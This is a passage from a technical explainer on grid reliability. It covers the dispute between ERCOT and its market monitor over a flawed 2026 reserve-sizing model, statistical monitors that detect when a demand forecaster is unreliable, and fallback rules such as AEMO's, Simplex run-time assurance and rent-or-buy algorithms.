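|---|---|---|---|
| Event to limit to once in ten years | Watch, or too little to replace fast reserves | Load shedding (reserves below 1,500 MW) | Load shedding (reserves below 1,500 MW) |
| Forecast errors | 6 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead | 1 hour ahead |
| How long batteries must sustain their output | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Average ECRS + Non-Spin | 5,108 MW | 2,842 MW | 2,126 MW |

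The monitor would also credit all available headroom but had not yet estimated the effect. Guarding against a Watch adds 922 MW to the monitor's base case, looking six hours ahead adds 1,212 MW, and the four-hour battery rule adds 624 MW.

The monitor calibrated its model to ERCOT's preliminary amounts. If those amounts already contained the error, the monitor's megawatt estimates are probably too low as well.

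The monitor's best argument is that the reserve should be sized to limit the chance of load shedding, not of a Watch, since a Watch harms nobody by itself. A regulator who wants more safety could halve the allowed chance of load shedding, which the monitor estimates would take only 215 MW more. ERCOT was following the commission's guidance to avoid Watches, and Mago replied that switching to load shedding would change the result in only about 1 percent of hours. In the other hours, the need to replace Regulation Up and RRS determines the amount.

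The replacement rule therefore matters more than the Watch. ERCOT defends the rule by arguing that Texas has no synchronously connected neighbours to supply replacements after a large trip. McDonald and Reimers (2026), writing for the monitor in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, reply that NERC's rules allow 90 minutes to restore contingency reserve and don't require ECRS and Non-Spin to do it. Batteries supply about 95 percent of Regulation, and only a minority of the qualified capacity is in use at any time, so dispatch could shift Regulation to other batteries within five minutes. This argument is convincing for a single trip on an ordinary day, but after several hours of shortage the other batteries may be empty too.

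Forecast errors six hours ahead are nearly twice as large as those one hour ahead. The monitor argues that high prices bring in idle plants. It also points out that ERCOT used a three-hour horizon from 2016 to 2022 and never shed load for lack of Non-Spin. ERCOT expects a shorter horizon to force it to order more plants to start. McDonald and Reimers respond that since ERCOT raised its reserves in 2022, such orders have been about ten times as common as before the 2021 storm. But ERCOT adopted larger reserves and more frequent orders as part of the same cautious policy, so the figures don't show what would happen if it changed only one of them.

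ERCOT and the monitor also disagree about how to count headroom. In 2025, the monitor criticised ERCOT for using average headroom with a discount. By 2026, the monitor was describing a simulation that drew on the whole range of past headroom. That would make a further discount unnecessary, but only if the simulation draws headroom and forecast errors from the same hours. If it draws them separately, it can pair a large forecast error with the ample headroom of a mild afternoon, so some discount is still needed.

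The monitor's wider concern is that too much reserve keeps prices low and discourages companies from building plants. ERCOT's large consumers broadly agreed, though they suggested crediting 50 percent of headroom rather than all of it. The commission sided with ERCOT for 2026, but RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Hints at Revisiting ERCOT Conservative Operations* (2025) reports that regulators were already considering ending the cautious policy.

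### What seven quiet months prove

The disclosure gave the monitor a new argument. ERCOT had bought far less reserve than its method required, yet McDonald and Reimers report that there was no Watch and that reserves never fell below 4,000 MW. The year was difficult because Winter Storm Fern hit in January and demand peaked in July at 91,134 MW, more than 5,000 MW above the 2023 record (ERCOT, 2026). The storm led only to a local transmission emergency (Warnken, 2026, *Talk with Texas RE*). McDonald and Reimers conclude that the model substantially overstates the risk.

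The absence of an event is weak evidence about rare events. If they occur at random at a steady rate, then:

chance of no event = e^(−events per year × years)

For the seven months from January to July, this gives:

| True rate | Chance of seven quiet months |
|---|---|
| One event in ten years | 94% |
| One a year | 56% |
| Two a year | 31% |
| Five a year | 5% |

A grid that met ERCOT's target of no more than one event in ten years would very probably have had no events in early 2026, but so would many grids with ten times the risk. ERCOT would need about 30 years without an event to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the target.

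Quiet months are much stronger evidence against a model that predicts frequent trouble. To compare options for 2027 on a common scale, ERCOT calculated Watch hours on the assumption that no headroom would be available. Its preferred inputs gave 311 hours a year, or about 180 in seven months. Even if these came in 20-hour episodes, there would be about nine episodes, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 9,000. The quiet months therefore show that the no-headroom assumption is badly wrong as a description of 2026. They don't refute the sizing model, because it does credit some headroom.

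A fairer test would compare what happened with what the sizing model predicts for a grid with 3,700 MW less than it requires. In the alignment example, taking 3,700 MW off the correct margin of 7,300 MW would raise the shortfalls from one hour in ten years to about 157 hours a year, and seven quiet months would be extremely unlikely. If extreme errors are more common than in that example, halving the margin might make shortfalls only eight times as frequent, or less than one hour a year, and a quiet 2026 would be unsurprising. ERCOT could settle the question by running the corrected model with the reserve amounts it had posted and reporting how many Watch hours the model predicts.

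### Reserve that nobody had planned

The calculation also assumes that the grid had 3,700 MW less to draw on, and it probably didn't. Since December 2025, ERCOT's market has chosen energy and reserve together every five minutes, and ERCOT points out that Non-Spin was cheap enough under this design for the market to buy more than planned. McDonald and Reimers also report that ERCOT bought thousands of megawatts above its Non-Spin target in most hours, which weakens their own argument based on the missing 3,700 MW.

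Headroom also generally exceeded ERCOT's forecast in the first half of 2026, partly because of new batteries. This supports the monitor on one point, since ERCOT had expected the new market to leave less headroom.

Operators may not have the same headroom next year, and the new batteries may not last through a long cold spell. Holt and Ögelman doubt that past headroom will persist as demand grows. Their employer would earn more from larger reserve purchases, but their concern is reasonable because the state's peak demand has just risen so much.

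Holt and Ögelman also suggest that orders to start plants may have hidden the problem before July. They count 1,716 plant-hours from January 1 to July 26, 64 percent of them for capacity reasons. On average, that is about one-third of a plant running at any time, far too little to replace 3,700 MW. The orders may still have mattered on a few tight days. A record of how much available capacity in the tightest hours was planned reserve, and how much was headroom or plants under orders, would be better evidence than the absence of a Watch.

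### Checks that could have caught the error

ERCOT could have tested the program on made-up data with a known answer. With normally distributed errors of the size in the alignment example, and no outages or headroom, the program should return a net risk of about 7,300 MW. An answer of 6,000 MW would reveal a fault before anyone used the program on real data. The same test can expose mistakes in the optimisation.

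Another check needed only the amounts that ERCOT published before the year began. The September correction shows that in some hours, ECRS and Non-Spin together were smaller than Regulation Up and RRS together. Under the approved formula, that could happen only if the headroom credit exceeded the risk even in a one-in-ten-year event, which is hard to believe. Comparing the two sums for all 288 values takes minutes in a spreadsheet. It would have given someone a reason to examine the model, though it wouldn't have revealed the size of the error.

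The market monitor had its own model. Its first memo, dated August 1, 2025, estimated that ERCOT's proposal would require 8.3 gigawatts (GW) of ECRS and Non-Spin (IMM, 2025). Three weeks later, after calibrating the model to ERCOT's preliminary amounts, the monitor lowered its estimate to 5.1 GW. The 3.2 GW difference is close to the error that ERCOT later disclosed. This may be partly a coincidence, since the two models differed in other ways, and the monitor warned the board that they gave different results even with the same settings. But calibrating one model to another removes the disagreement that makes a second model useful. ERCOT and the monitor could have run both models on the same small set of inputs until they found out why the results differed.

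Once the reserves were in use, ERCOT could have compared the simulated errors with real ones. It already tracks the average error of its day-ahead net load forecast each month against a goal of 4,000 MW. A similar record for forecasts made six hours ahead would show how often errors exceeded the model's 95th percentile. In the alignment example, errors would exceed that level in about 37 hours in January if the model were correct, and in about 67 with the faulty model. Because errors persist from hour to hour, one month might not be conclusive. By the end of June, the totals would be about 217 and 389 hours.

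## Detecting that a forecaster is out of its range

Even with a good record of forecast errors, ERCOT might have needed months to confirm the fault in its 2026 reserve model. Operators want to know much sooner when a forecaster is unreliable, ideally before they act on its output. A monitor is a check that runs alongside a forecaster and signals when operators should not rely on it. It can track the forecaster's inputs, its outputs or, once the actual values arrive, its errors.

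### Unfamiliar inputs

One way to check inputs is to measure how far today's values lie from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how the inputs usually vary together. With two inputs, the operator expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its training average (a and b), finds their correlation in the training data (r), and calculates:

distance = √((a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²))

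The operator then calculates the same distance for a set of ordinary past days and sets the alarm threshold so that only 1 percent of those days exceed it. For two normally distributed inputs, the threshold is about 3.

Suppose the inputs are yesterday's temperature and yesterday's demand, and their winter correlation is −0.8 because demand is high on cold days. If temperature was two standard deviations below average and demand was two above, the distance is 2.1 and there is no alarm. If both were two standard deviations above average, the distance is 6.3. Neither value is remarkable alone, but such high demand on a mild day is, and a faulty meter might explain it.

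Other input monitors compare a batch of recent values with the training data, and they can raise false alarms constantly when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five such monitors on census data for simulated 30-day periods in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which compares the share of values in each of ten bins, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on only 1.6 days when each had 200. An hourly forecaster receives 24 new temperatures a day, so it needs more than eight days to collect 200. Real temperatures would probably cause more false alarms than Singh's randomly drawn records, because they persist from hour to hour.

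Checks for faulty meters have a similar problem. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (2026) describes a test on 12 buildings in which three meters showed the same reading for long periods even when working normally. On those three, the check for a stuck meter had to wait at least 62 hours before reporting a fault, so it could not detect one that lasted eight hours.

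### Disagreement among models

An operator can monitor a forecaster's outputs by training several models for the same task and measuring how much they disagree. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), a paper on fusion reactors, divides the standard deviation of the models' predictions by the average standard deviation on validation data, so a score of 3 means three times the usual disagreement. In the quarter of test cases with the most disagreement, the average error was about six times as large as in the quarter with the least.

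ERCOT's operators already do something like this by eye when they see a large gap between demand forecasts and call the forecasting group. Another output check is for implausible jumps. If the forecast for tomorrow evening drops by 8,000 MW between two hourly updates while the weather forecast hardly changes, the likely cause is a bad input or a software fault.

### A running sum of errors

A single large error may be bad luck, but a long run of moderate errors in the same direction probably isn't. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds such errors up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives the rule, which for forecast errors is:

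next sum = the larger of 0 and (sum + error ÷ standard deviation − allowance)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The allowance pulls the sum back towards zero while the forecaster works normally. The best allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

On the grid from earlier examples, errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. If the operator checks the error at each day's evening peak and wants to detect a forecast that has become 1,000 MW too low on average, the allowance should be 0.5. A threshold of 4.1 then gives a false alarm about once a year.

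| Day | Error | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1,500 MW | 1.0 |
| 2 | +800 MW | 1.3 |
| 3 | +1,600 MW | 2.4 |
| 4 | +1,300 MW | 3.2 |
| 5 | +1,500 MW | 4.2 (alarm) |

None of these errors exceeded the grid's margin of 1,645 MW, so the alarm came before the first shortfall.

The detection delay is the time from a change to the first alarm. With these settings, it averages about four weeks for a shift of 500 MW, eight or nine days for 1,000 MW and three days for 2,000 MW. Raising the threshold to 5.1 makes false alarms almost three times as rare, at one in 1,000 days, and adds about two days to the delay for a 1,000 MW shift. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) states that the time between false alarms generally grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows linearly.

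These figures assume that each day's error is independent of the previous day's. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous ones and add up only what the prediction missed. A plain running sum can also be slow to show that errors have grown in both directions, so *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) uses squared forecast errors instead.

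### What each kind misses

| Monitor | Earliest warning | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Before anyone uses the forecast | A changed relation between weather and demand | Unusual weather that the forecaster handles well |
| Outputs | Before anyone uses the forecast | An error that all the models share | Models that disagree but are right on average |
| Errors | After the actual values arrive | The first days of any change | A run of bad luck |

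If new data centres raise demand in ordinary weather, a monitor that checks only weather and calendar inputs has nothing unusual to detect. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this weakness on artificial data streams of 20,000 observations with a change halfway through. These are the results for a monitor of inputs, a running-sum monitor of errors, and Oda's own monitor, which tests separately whether the inputs have changed and whether their relation to the outcome has:

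| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | Delay when detected (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0% | Every changed relation | 1,000 |
| Running sum of errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Oda's combined monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The combined monitor looks clearly best, but with hourly data its delay would be about three to ten weeks. When Oda adjusted the running sum until it gave no false alarms, it missed every change in one of the test series.

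Unfamiliar inputs also don't always make forecasts worse. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) compared the size of nine shifts in road traffic data with the errors of two general forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. In all three datasets, the largest measured shift was from peak to off-peak hours, and both models became more accurate. Among the shifts over time, the worst failure was on San Diego weekends, where Chronos-2's error rose by 29 percent, although this was the smallest measured shift in its dataset. Both models rescale recent data before forecasting, so a change in the overall level of traffic increases the measured shift without making forecasting harder. Similarly, record heat could trigger an input alarm on the learned weather ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested, even though they forecast it better than the physics model did.

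Disagreement between models is a poor warning if they learned from the same data. In the earlier example of demand at −10°C, five decision-tree models would all give about the same flat forecast, and their agreement would look reassuring. Training the same model again from a different random start may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that two language models that differed only in this way had more strongly correlated errors than a typical pair of different models. Those models graded text, which is very different from forecasting demand, but the reason for the correlation is similar.

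Error monitors can detect all of these failures, but only after they occur. In the earlier example of a four-day storm, a daily running sum of errors would probably raise an alarm at the end of the first day. The day-ahead reserve for the second day would already be set by then, so operators could adjust the reserve only from the third day onward.

### One real alarm in twelve

Suppose one day in 200 is truly abnormal. A monitor catches 90 percent of abnormal days and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of normal ones. In 200 days, it gives:

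- real alarms: 1 × 90 percent = 0.9
- false alarms: 199 × 5 percent = 9.95

Suppose one day in 200 is abnormal, and a monitor detects 90% of abnormal days but also raises an alarm on 5% of normal ones. Over 200 days, it raises about 10.9 alarms on average, of which only 0.9, or one in twelve, are real. The monitor is fairly good, but normal days are so common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. When there is no alarm, the chance that the day is abnormal falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,900.

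A control room with this monitor would get about 20 alarms a year, and eleven in twelve would be false. An operator who ignored them all would learn from experience that ignoring them was safe. Singh warns that engineers faced with frequent alarms start to ignore or disable them.

A graded response starts with inexpensive measures, so the operator can afford false alarms. After one alarm, the operator might check the data feeds and hold another 1,000 MW of reserve for the day. At the earlier price of $10 per megawatt per hour, that reserve costs $240,000. With one real alarm in twelve, the operator spends about $2.9 million for each abnormal day caught. At $5,000 per megawatt-hour of shortage, this is worthwhile if the extra reserve prevents at least 580 megawatt-hours of load shedding on that day, an amount it can supply in less than an hour.

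More drastic steps can wait until a second monitor also raises an alarm. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 62 percent of double alarms are real, though both monitors raise an alarm on only 81 percent of abnormal days. However, the two may make the same mistakes if they use the same weather feed. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only one double alarm in seven is real.

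In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a graded system that could do nothing, alert a person, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Results across 13 data streams were mixed. On streams where they knew when the change began, the system retrained too early one-eighth to one-third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm. But policies that retrained often had better overall results when retraining was cheap. When retraining was expensive, the graded system had an advantage on some streams. Starting extra power plants is also expensive, so the case for graded responses is probably stronger in a control room than these averages suggest.

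### Tests on electricity demand and similar data

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. Its monitor predicts each day's average forecast error from earlier days' errors and looks for a lasting shift in the difference between the predicted and actual values. On data from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic United States, the monitor raised an alarm on April 5, 2020, about four weeks after March 9, its estimated date for a fall in demand of about 3,900 MW. It raised a second alarm on June 22, about three weeks after June 2, its estimated date for the recovery.

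Over nine years of New England data, the monitor raised 11 alarms, eight of which pointed to dates within days of a documented event, such as the ice storm of December 2008. If the other three were false, the false alarm rate was one every three years. The forecasts used actual temperatures instead of predicted ones, so errors in weather forecasts could not cause alarms or hide changes.

Nikseresht's monitor is slow partly because it allows for persistent errors. In simulations with strong persistence, a version that ignored it raised a false alarm after 75 days on average, while the full version averaged at least 1,813 days. But allowing for persistence also makes a real shift harder to detect, because the shift resembles ordinary persistent errors. Nikseresht calculates the detection delay when the monitor raises at most one false alarm in five years on average. For a shift as large as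 the typical unpredicted part of a daily error, the delay is 16 days without persistence and 350 days with strong persistence. For a shift twice as large, the delays are 4 and 14 days.

The alarms hardly changed the accuracy of the forecasts, because the forecaster already corrected itself using the previous two weeks of errors. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) reports a similar result for cloud computing workloads. One standard error detector raised a single alarm in 301 steps, and updating the model every five steps without a detector was as accurate as using the detector the paper proposes. For gradual changes, regular updating may therefore provide most of the gain in accuracy, and alarms are mainly useful for showing operators that something has happened and when it began.

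Combining monitors can shorten the delay in detecting a change. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a test on supply-chain forecasts, an error monitor detected 92 percent of changes but took 12 days. Statistical tests took six days and gave more false alarms. A combination detected 97.8 percent in an average of 4.2 days, with about one false alarm a month. If demand patterns change less than once a month, most of the combination's alarms would be false.

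Average detection delays can be misleading because they usually leave out the changes that a monitor never detects, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out. A monitor that catches only sudden changes can look faster than one that also catches slow ones. Analyses done years later are also a poor guide to how quickly a monitor would detect a change. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) dates the two largest changes in French demand between 2018 and 2023 to the start of the first lockdown and the start of the energy-saving campaign of October 2022. It used data from before and after each change, whereas an operator on the first morning of a lockdown has only the earlier data.

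### Failures that leave no trace

No algorithm can detect a change that does not show in its input data. Two Tuesdays can have the same weather forecast, the same recent demand and the same output from every model, yet on one of them a new data centre starts to draw 1,000 MW at six in the evening. A monitor that uses only these data must give the same result on both days, so it either misses the new load or raises a false alarm on the ordinary day. To tell the days apart, the operator needs new information, such as a call from the data centre.

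A monitor can detect record weather from the forecaster's inputs, but it can't tell from them whether the forecast is wrong. When new inputs barely overlap with the old ones, Oda's monitor gives a separate result, reporting that the data are not enough to tell whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

Operators know some limits that are not in the data. A solar farm produces nothing at night, and a data centre cannot draw more power than its grid connection can carry. If that connection is 1,000 MW, the operator can hold a 1,000 MW margin without predicting when the demand will arrive. Stated limits are less dependable than physical ones, since most of the failures caused by freezing in Texas in 2021 happened at temperatures that the plants were supposed to withstand.

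Nikseresht builds one physical limit into the forecaster itself, that colder weather cannot reduce the demand for heating. This rule would not have caught the flat forecast at −10°C, because it allows demand to stay constant as the temperature drops. A stricter rule that demand must rise by at least 500 MW for each degree below freezing would have caught it, but someone would have to justify that number with evidence about buildings and heaters.

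Operators can use stress scenarios to find such a failure before real weather causes it. In October, for example, an operator can give the forecaster a week of temperatures colder than any in its training data, compare the forecast with an engineering estimate of heating demand, and check whether any monitor raises an alarm. This method tests only the scenarios that someone thinks to include.

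## Fallback rules

A fallback rule sets out in advance what to do when an alarm sounds. It has four parts: a trigger, a substitute for the usual forecaster, the time needed to switch, and a condition for switching back.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has a rule with all four. Owners of wind and solar farms may send it their own forecasts of each farm's output five minutes ahead, and AEMO uses them in dispatch if they are at least as accurate as its own. AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out what happens when they are not:

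| Part | AEMO's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The forecast arrives less than 10 seconds before the dispatch interval, fails a weekly accuracy test, or contains a gross error that the control room notices |
| What takes over | AEMO's own forecast |
| Time needed | Almost none, because AEMO's forecast is already running |
| Return | After a late forecast, the next one on time; otherwise, a pass in a later weekly test |

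The weekly test compares the owner's forecast with AEMO's over the past one, four and eight weeks. The owner's forecast passes if, in at least one of these periods, its average error and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, are both no worse than AEMO's. An improved model can therefore return to use quickly, but a model that fails in storms can also return after one calm week. If there are too few data for a test, nothing changes.

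Because the test is relative, the trigger becomes stricter whenever AEMO improves its own forecast. According to WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, AEMO gave owners about three months' grace after one such upgrade, then started rejecting forecasts again in February 2023.

### What can take over

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
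| Simpler statistical forecast | Still responds to the weather | Often uses the same weather data as the main forecaster |
| Yesterday's values | Need only meter readings | Wrong when the weather or type of day changes |
| Conservative fixed schedule | Needs no current data | Expensive, and may still be too low in record weather |
| Human operator | Can use information that no model has | Slow, and loses skill without practice |
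| Shutting part of the service down | Reduces the need itself | Harms the customers affected |

The best fallback depends on how far ahead the operator needs a forecast. For five minutes ahead, a plant's latest measured output is a reasonable forecast, and AEMO's procedure lists it among the defaults for when AEMO's own system produces no forecast. For a day ahead, repeating recent values can be dangerous. In the earlier example, where demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree below freezing, yesterday's values would be 5,000 MW too low if the temperature fell from 0°C to −5°C overnight.

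A failure in British air traffic control on August 28, 2023 tested the last two options in the table. When the automatic flight-planning systems stopped, staff entered flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, less than a tenth of the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. Controllers restricted departures to match. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure, but the disruption affected over 700,000 travelers and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

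A grid operator who loses a forecaster should rarely have to shut anything down, because it can usually schedule more plants instead.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is a standard design in control engineering for using a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the complex one is about to cause danger.

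The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain this with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. For a car that brakes at a steady rate:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

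At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch takes one second, the car needs 60 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a further margin for the distance the system can move between checks. With a check every half-second, this adds 10 metres, so the decision module has to act at least 70 metres from the wall.

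Engineers call the wider practice run-time assurance. One system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, takes over from a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

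Auto GCAS acts very late on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that the system should step in only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, after an alert pilot would already have reacted. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots turn the system off.

The system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design, because the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met. An unlatched design switches back as soon as the trigger clears, so it can switch back and forth repeatedly near the threshold. The same could happen if a forecaster were put back in use after every good hour. Requiring its errors to stay smaller than the fallback's for, say, a week would prevent most of this switching.

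Run-time assurance is also used or studied beyond fighters. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers among the applications of Simplex, and *GURU* (2026) cites recent work on spacecraft.

The backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks each proposed plan while the system runs. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, the neural networks steering groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

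Simplex suits a neural network that replaces a dispatch solver, because software can check every answer against the limits of the plants and lines, and the ordinary solver can take over when an answer fails. It suits a demand forecaster less well, because nobody can check today whether tomorrow's forecast is right. But an operator can check whether the plan built on the forecast would still work if net load reached the fallback's forecast plus its margin. If the plan fails this check for six o'clock, and the available plants need three hours to start, the operator has to act by three o'clock.

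Developers hope that this design will let them retrain the learned part without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that this works only under certain conditions, which a common way of certifying such systems violates. One reason for caution is that a more accurate forecaster may lead a grid operator to run fewer plants. That would leave less headroom for the fallback, making recovery harder even though the switch hasn't changed.

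### Sizing for the loss of a forecaster

Grid operators hold reserve for the loss of their largest plant, and they can prepare for the loss of a forecaster in the same way. Suppose, as an illustration, that errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW for the main forecast and 1,800 MW for the fallback. For 95 percent coverage:

- main margin = 1.645 × 1,000 = 1,645 MW
- fallback margin = 1.645 × 1,800 = 2,961 MW

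The operator therefore needs about 1,316 MW more and must be able to draw on it within the switching time. With the old margin, the grid would fall short in 18 percent of hours instead of 5 percent.

The two forecasts may also disagree. If the main one predicts a net load of 40,000 MW and the fallback predicts 41,000 MW, then:

extra capacity = (41,000 + 2,961) − (40,000 + 1,645) = 2,316 MW

Holding the 1,316 MW all year would cost about $115 million at the earlier price of $10 per megawatt per hour. Buying it only when the forecaster is out of use, perhaps five days a year, would cost about $1.6 million. The cheaper plan works if the operator can get the capacity in time, which is likely when the forecaster fails the evening before the peak but not when it fails an hour before. But both forecasts are more accurate at short range, so the operator should repeat the calculation for each lead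 time.

The extra margin has to come on top of the contingency reserve, because a large plant may trip while the forecaster is out of use, which can last for days. On a grid with 50 large plant trips a year, spread at random, the chance of at least one during a five-day forecaster outage is about 50 percent.

Control rooms lose software often enough to justify this planning. NERC analysed 521 events from October 2013 to April 2019 in which North American control rooms lost functions of the software they use to monitor and control the grid, or nearly eight a month. Few of these events may have involved a forecaster. Companies reported them voluntarily, so the true number may be higher. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from NATF, an association of transmission companies, describes a "spare tire" approach to running a grid after both the primary and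 backup control systems fail.

### Limiting the cost of a bad forecast

An operator can also use a forecast in a way that limits the damage from errors, without having to detect them. Computer scientists call such methods algorithms with predictions. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) works through the rent-or-buy problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy them once.

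The same problem arises with a backup plant. Suppose a shortage will last an unknown number of hours. Emergency imports cost $10,000 an hour. Starting the plant costs $100,000, and we assume for simplicity that it then runs for free. In hindsight, the best choice is to start the plant at once if the shortage lasts more than ten hours, and to keep importing otherwise.

Without a forecast, the operator can import for nine hours and start the plant at the beginning of the tenth. This costs at most $190,000, compared with $100,000 for the best choice. In general, this rule never costs more than twice the best choice, and no rule that uses neither a forecast nor randomness can guarantee a better ratio.

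Trusting a forecast completely gives the best result when the forecast is right but doesn't limit how much the operator can overpay when it is wrong. If the operator expects a five-hour shortage and it lasts 100 hours, the operator pays $1 million for imports instead of $100,000 for the plant.

Kumar and colleagues' rule lets the forecast change the starting time without removing the limit. The operator chooses a number k between 0 and 1, where a lower k means more trust in the forecast. With a break-even point of ten hours:

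- if the forecast is ten hours or more, start the plant at the beginning of hour 10 × k
- if the forecast is shorter, start it at the beginning of hour 10 ÷ k

The cost is then at most 1 + k times the best possible when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/k times the best possible no matter how wrong the forecast is. The first guarantee is called consistency and the second robustness.

| k | Start if forecast is long | Start if forecast is short | Cost limit, forecast right | Cost limit, any forecast |
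|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hour 2 | Hour 50 | 1.2 times the best | 6 times the best |
| 0.5 | Hour 5 | Hour 20 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 1 (ignore the forecast) | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | 2 times | 2 times |

The second limit comes from two bad cases. After a long forecast, the shortage may end just after the plant starts. With k = 0.5, the operator then pays $140,000 for a five-hour shortage that imports would have covered for $50,000, or 2.8 times as much. After a short forecast, the shortage may last 20 hours or more, so the operator pays for 19 hours of imports and then the plant, a total of $290,000 instead of $100,000.

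Choosing the starting hour at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers both limits. When k = 0.5 and starting the plant costs much more than an hour of imports, they fall to about 1.27 and 2.54 on average. An operator might struggle to explain to a regulator why the starting hour was chosen at random.

Researchers have begun to apply the approach to energy. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) covers energy purchases where peaks matter. Its algorithm receives a suggested purchase for each period and keeps the total cost within a chosen percentage of the cost of following the suggestions. A second limit, relative to the best possible cost, holds however bad the suggestions are. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites earlier work on energy scheduling and energy markets, as well as research on how brittle the best trade-offs can be. The table shows this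 brittleness at k = 0.5, where changing the forecast from nine hours to ten moves the start from hour 20 to hour 5.

These limits apply to cost and assume the operator can always keep renting. But in February 2021, ERCOT could import very little power at any price. If "renting" means cutting off customers, a guarantee of at most three times the smallest possible harm offers little reassurance. The method can help an operator decide when to pay for a backup, but the operator still needs the safety margin.

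### Fallbacks that decay

One objection to fallback rules is that people tend to neglect equipment they rarely use. New Zealand had this problem on August 9, 2021, when record demand on a very cold evening forced its grid operator, Transpower, to order cuts. Transpower used a 14-year-old program to divide the cuts among local power companies. The program's figures required some companies to disconnect large numbers of customers and gave others limits above what they were already using. Transpower stopped using the program after the companies questioned the figures. It would have repeated the errors when power was restored.

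The Electricity Authority's *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021) reports that staff had practised with this program every year but had never used it in a real national emergency. The practice evidently didn't reveal the fault. The regulator recommended yearly exercises for the whole industry and regular updates of emergency tools as the networks change. A government inquiry, MBIE's *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021*, concluded that no household needed to lose anything except hot water heating. There was enough flexible demand, but Transpower lacked up-to-date information about it.

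A fallback forecaster also becomes less accurate over time. A simple model fitted in 2022 and never updated will not account for any data centre built since, and its errors may be much larger than the 1,800 MW in the plan. The fallback needs refitting and testing as often as the main model.

People lose skills too. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American aviation safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes. A forecaster who has spent five years approving a model's forecast every morning may likewise be out of practice at making their own.

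### Fallbacks that share a cause

The British flight-planning failure began with a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software picked the wrong one, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut itself down to protect controllers from bad data. The backup system then received the same plan and failed in the same way, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

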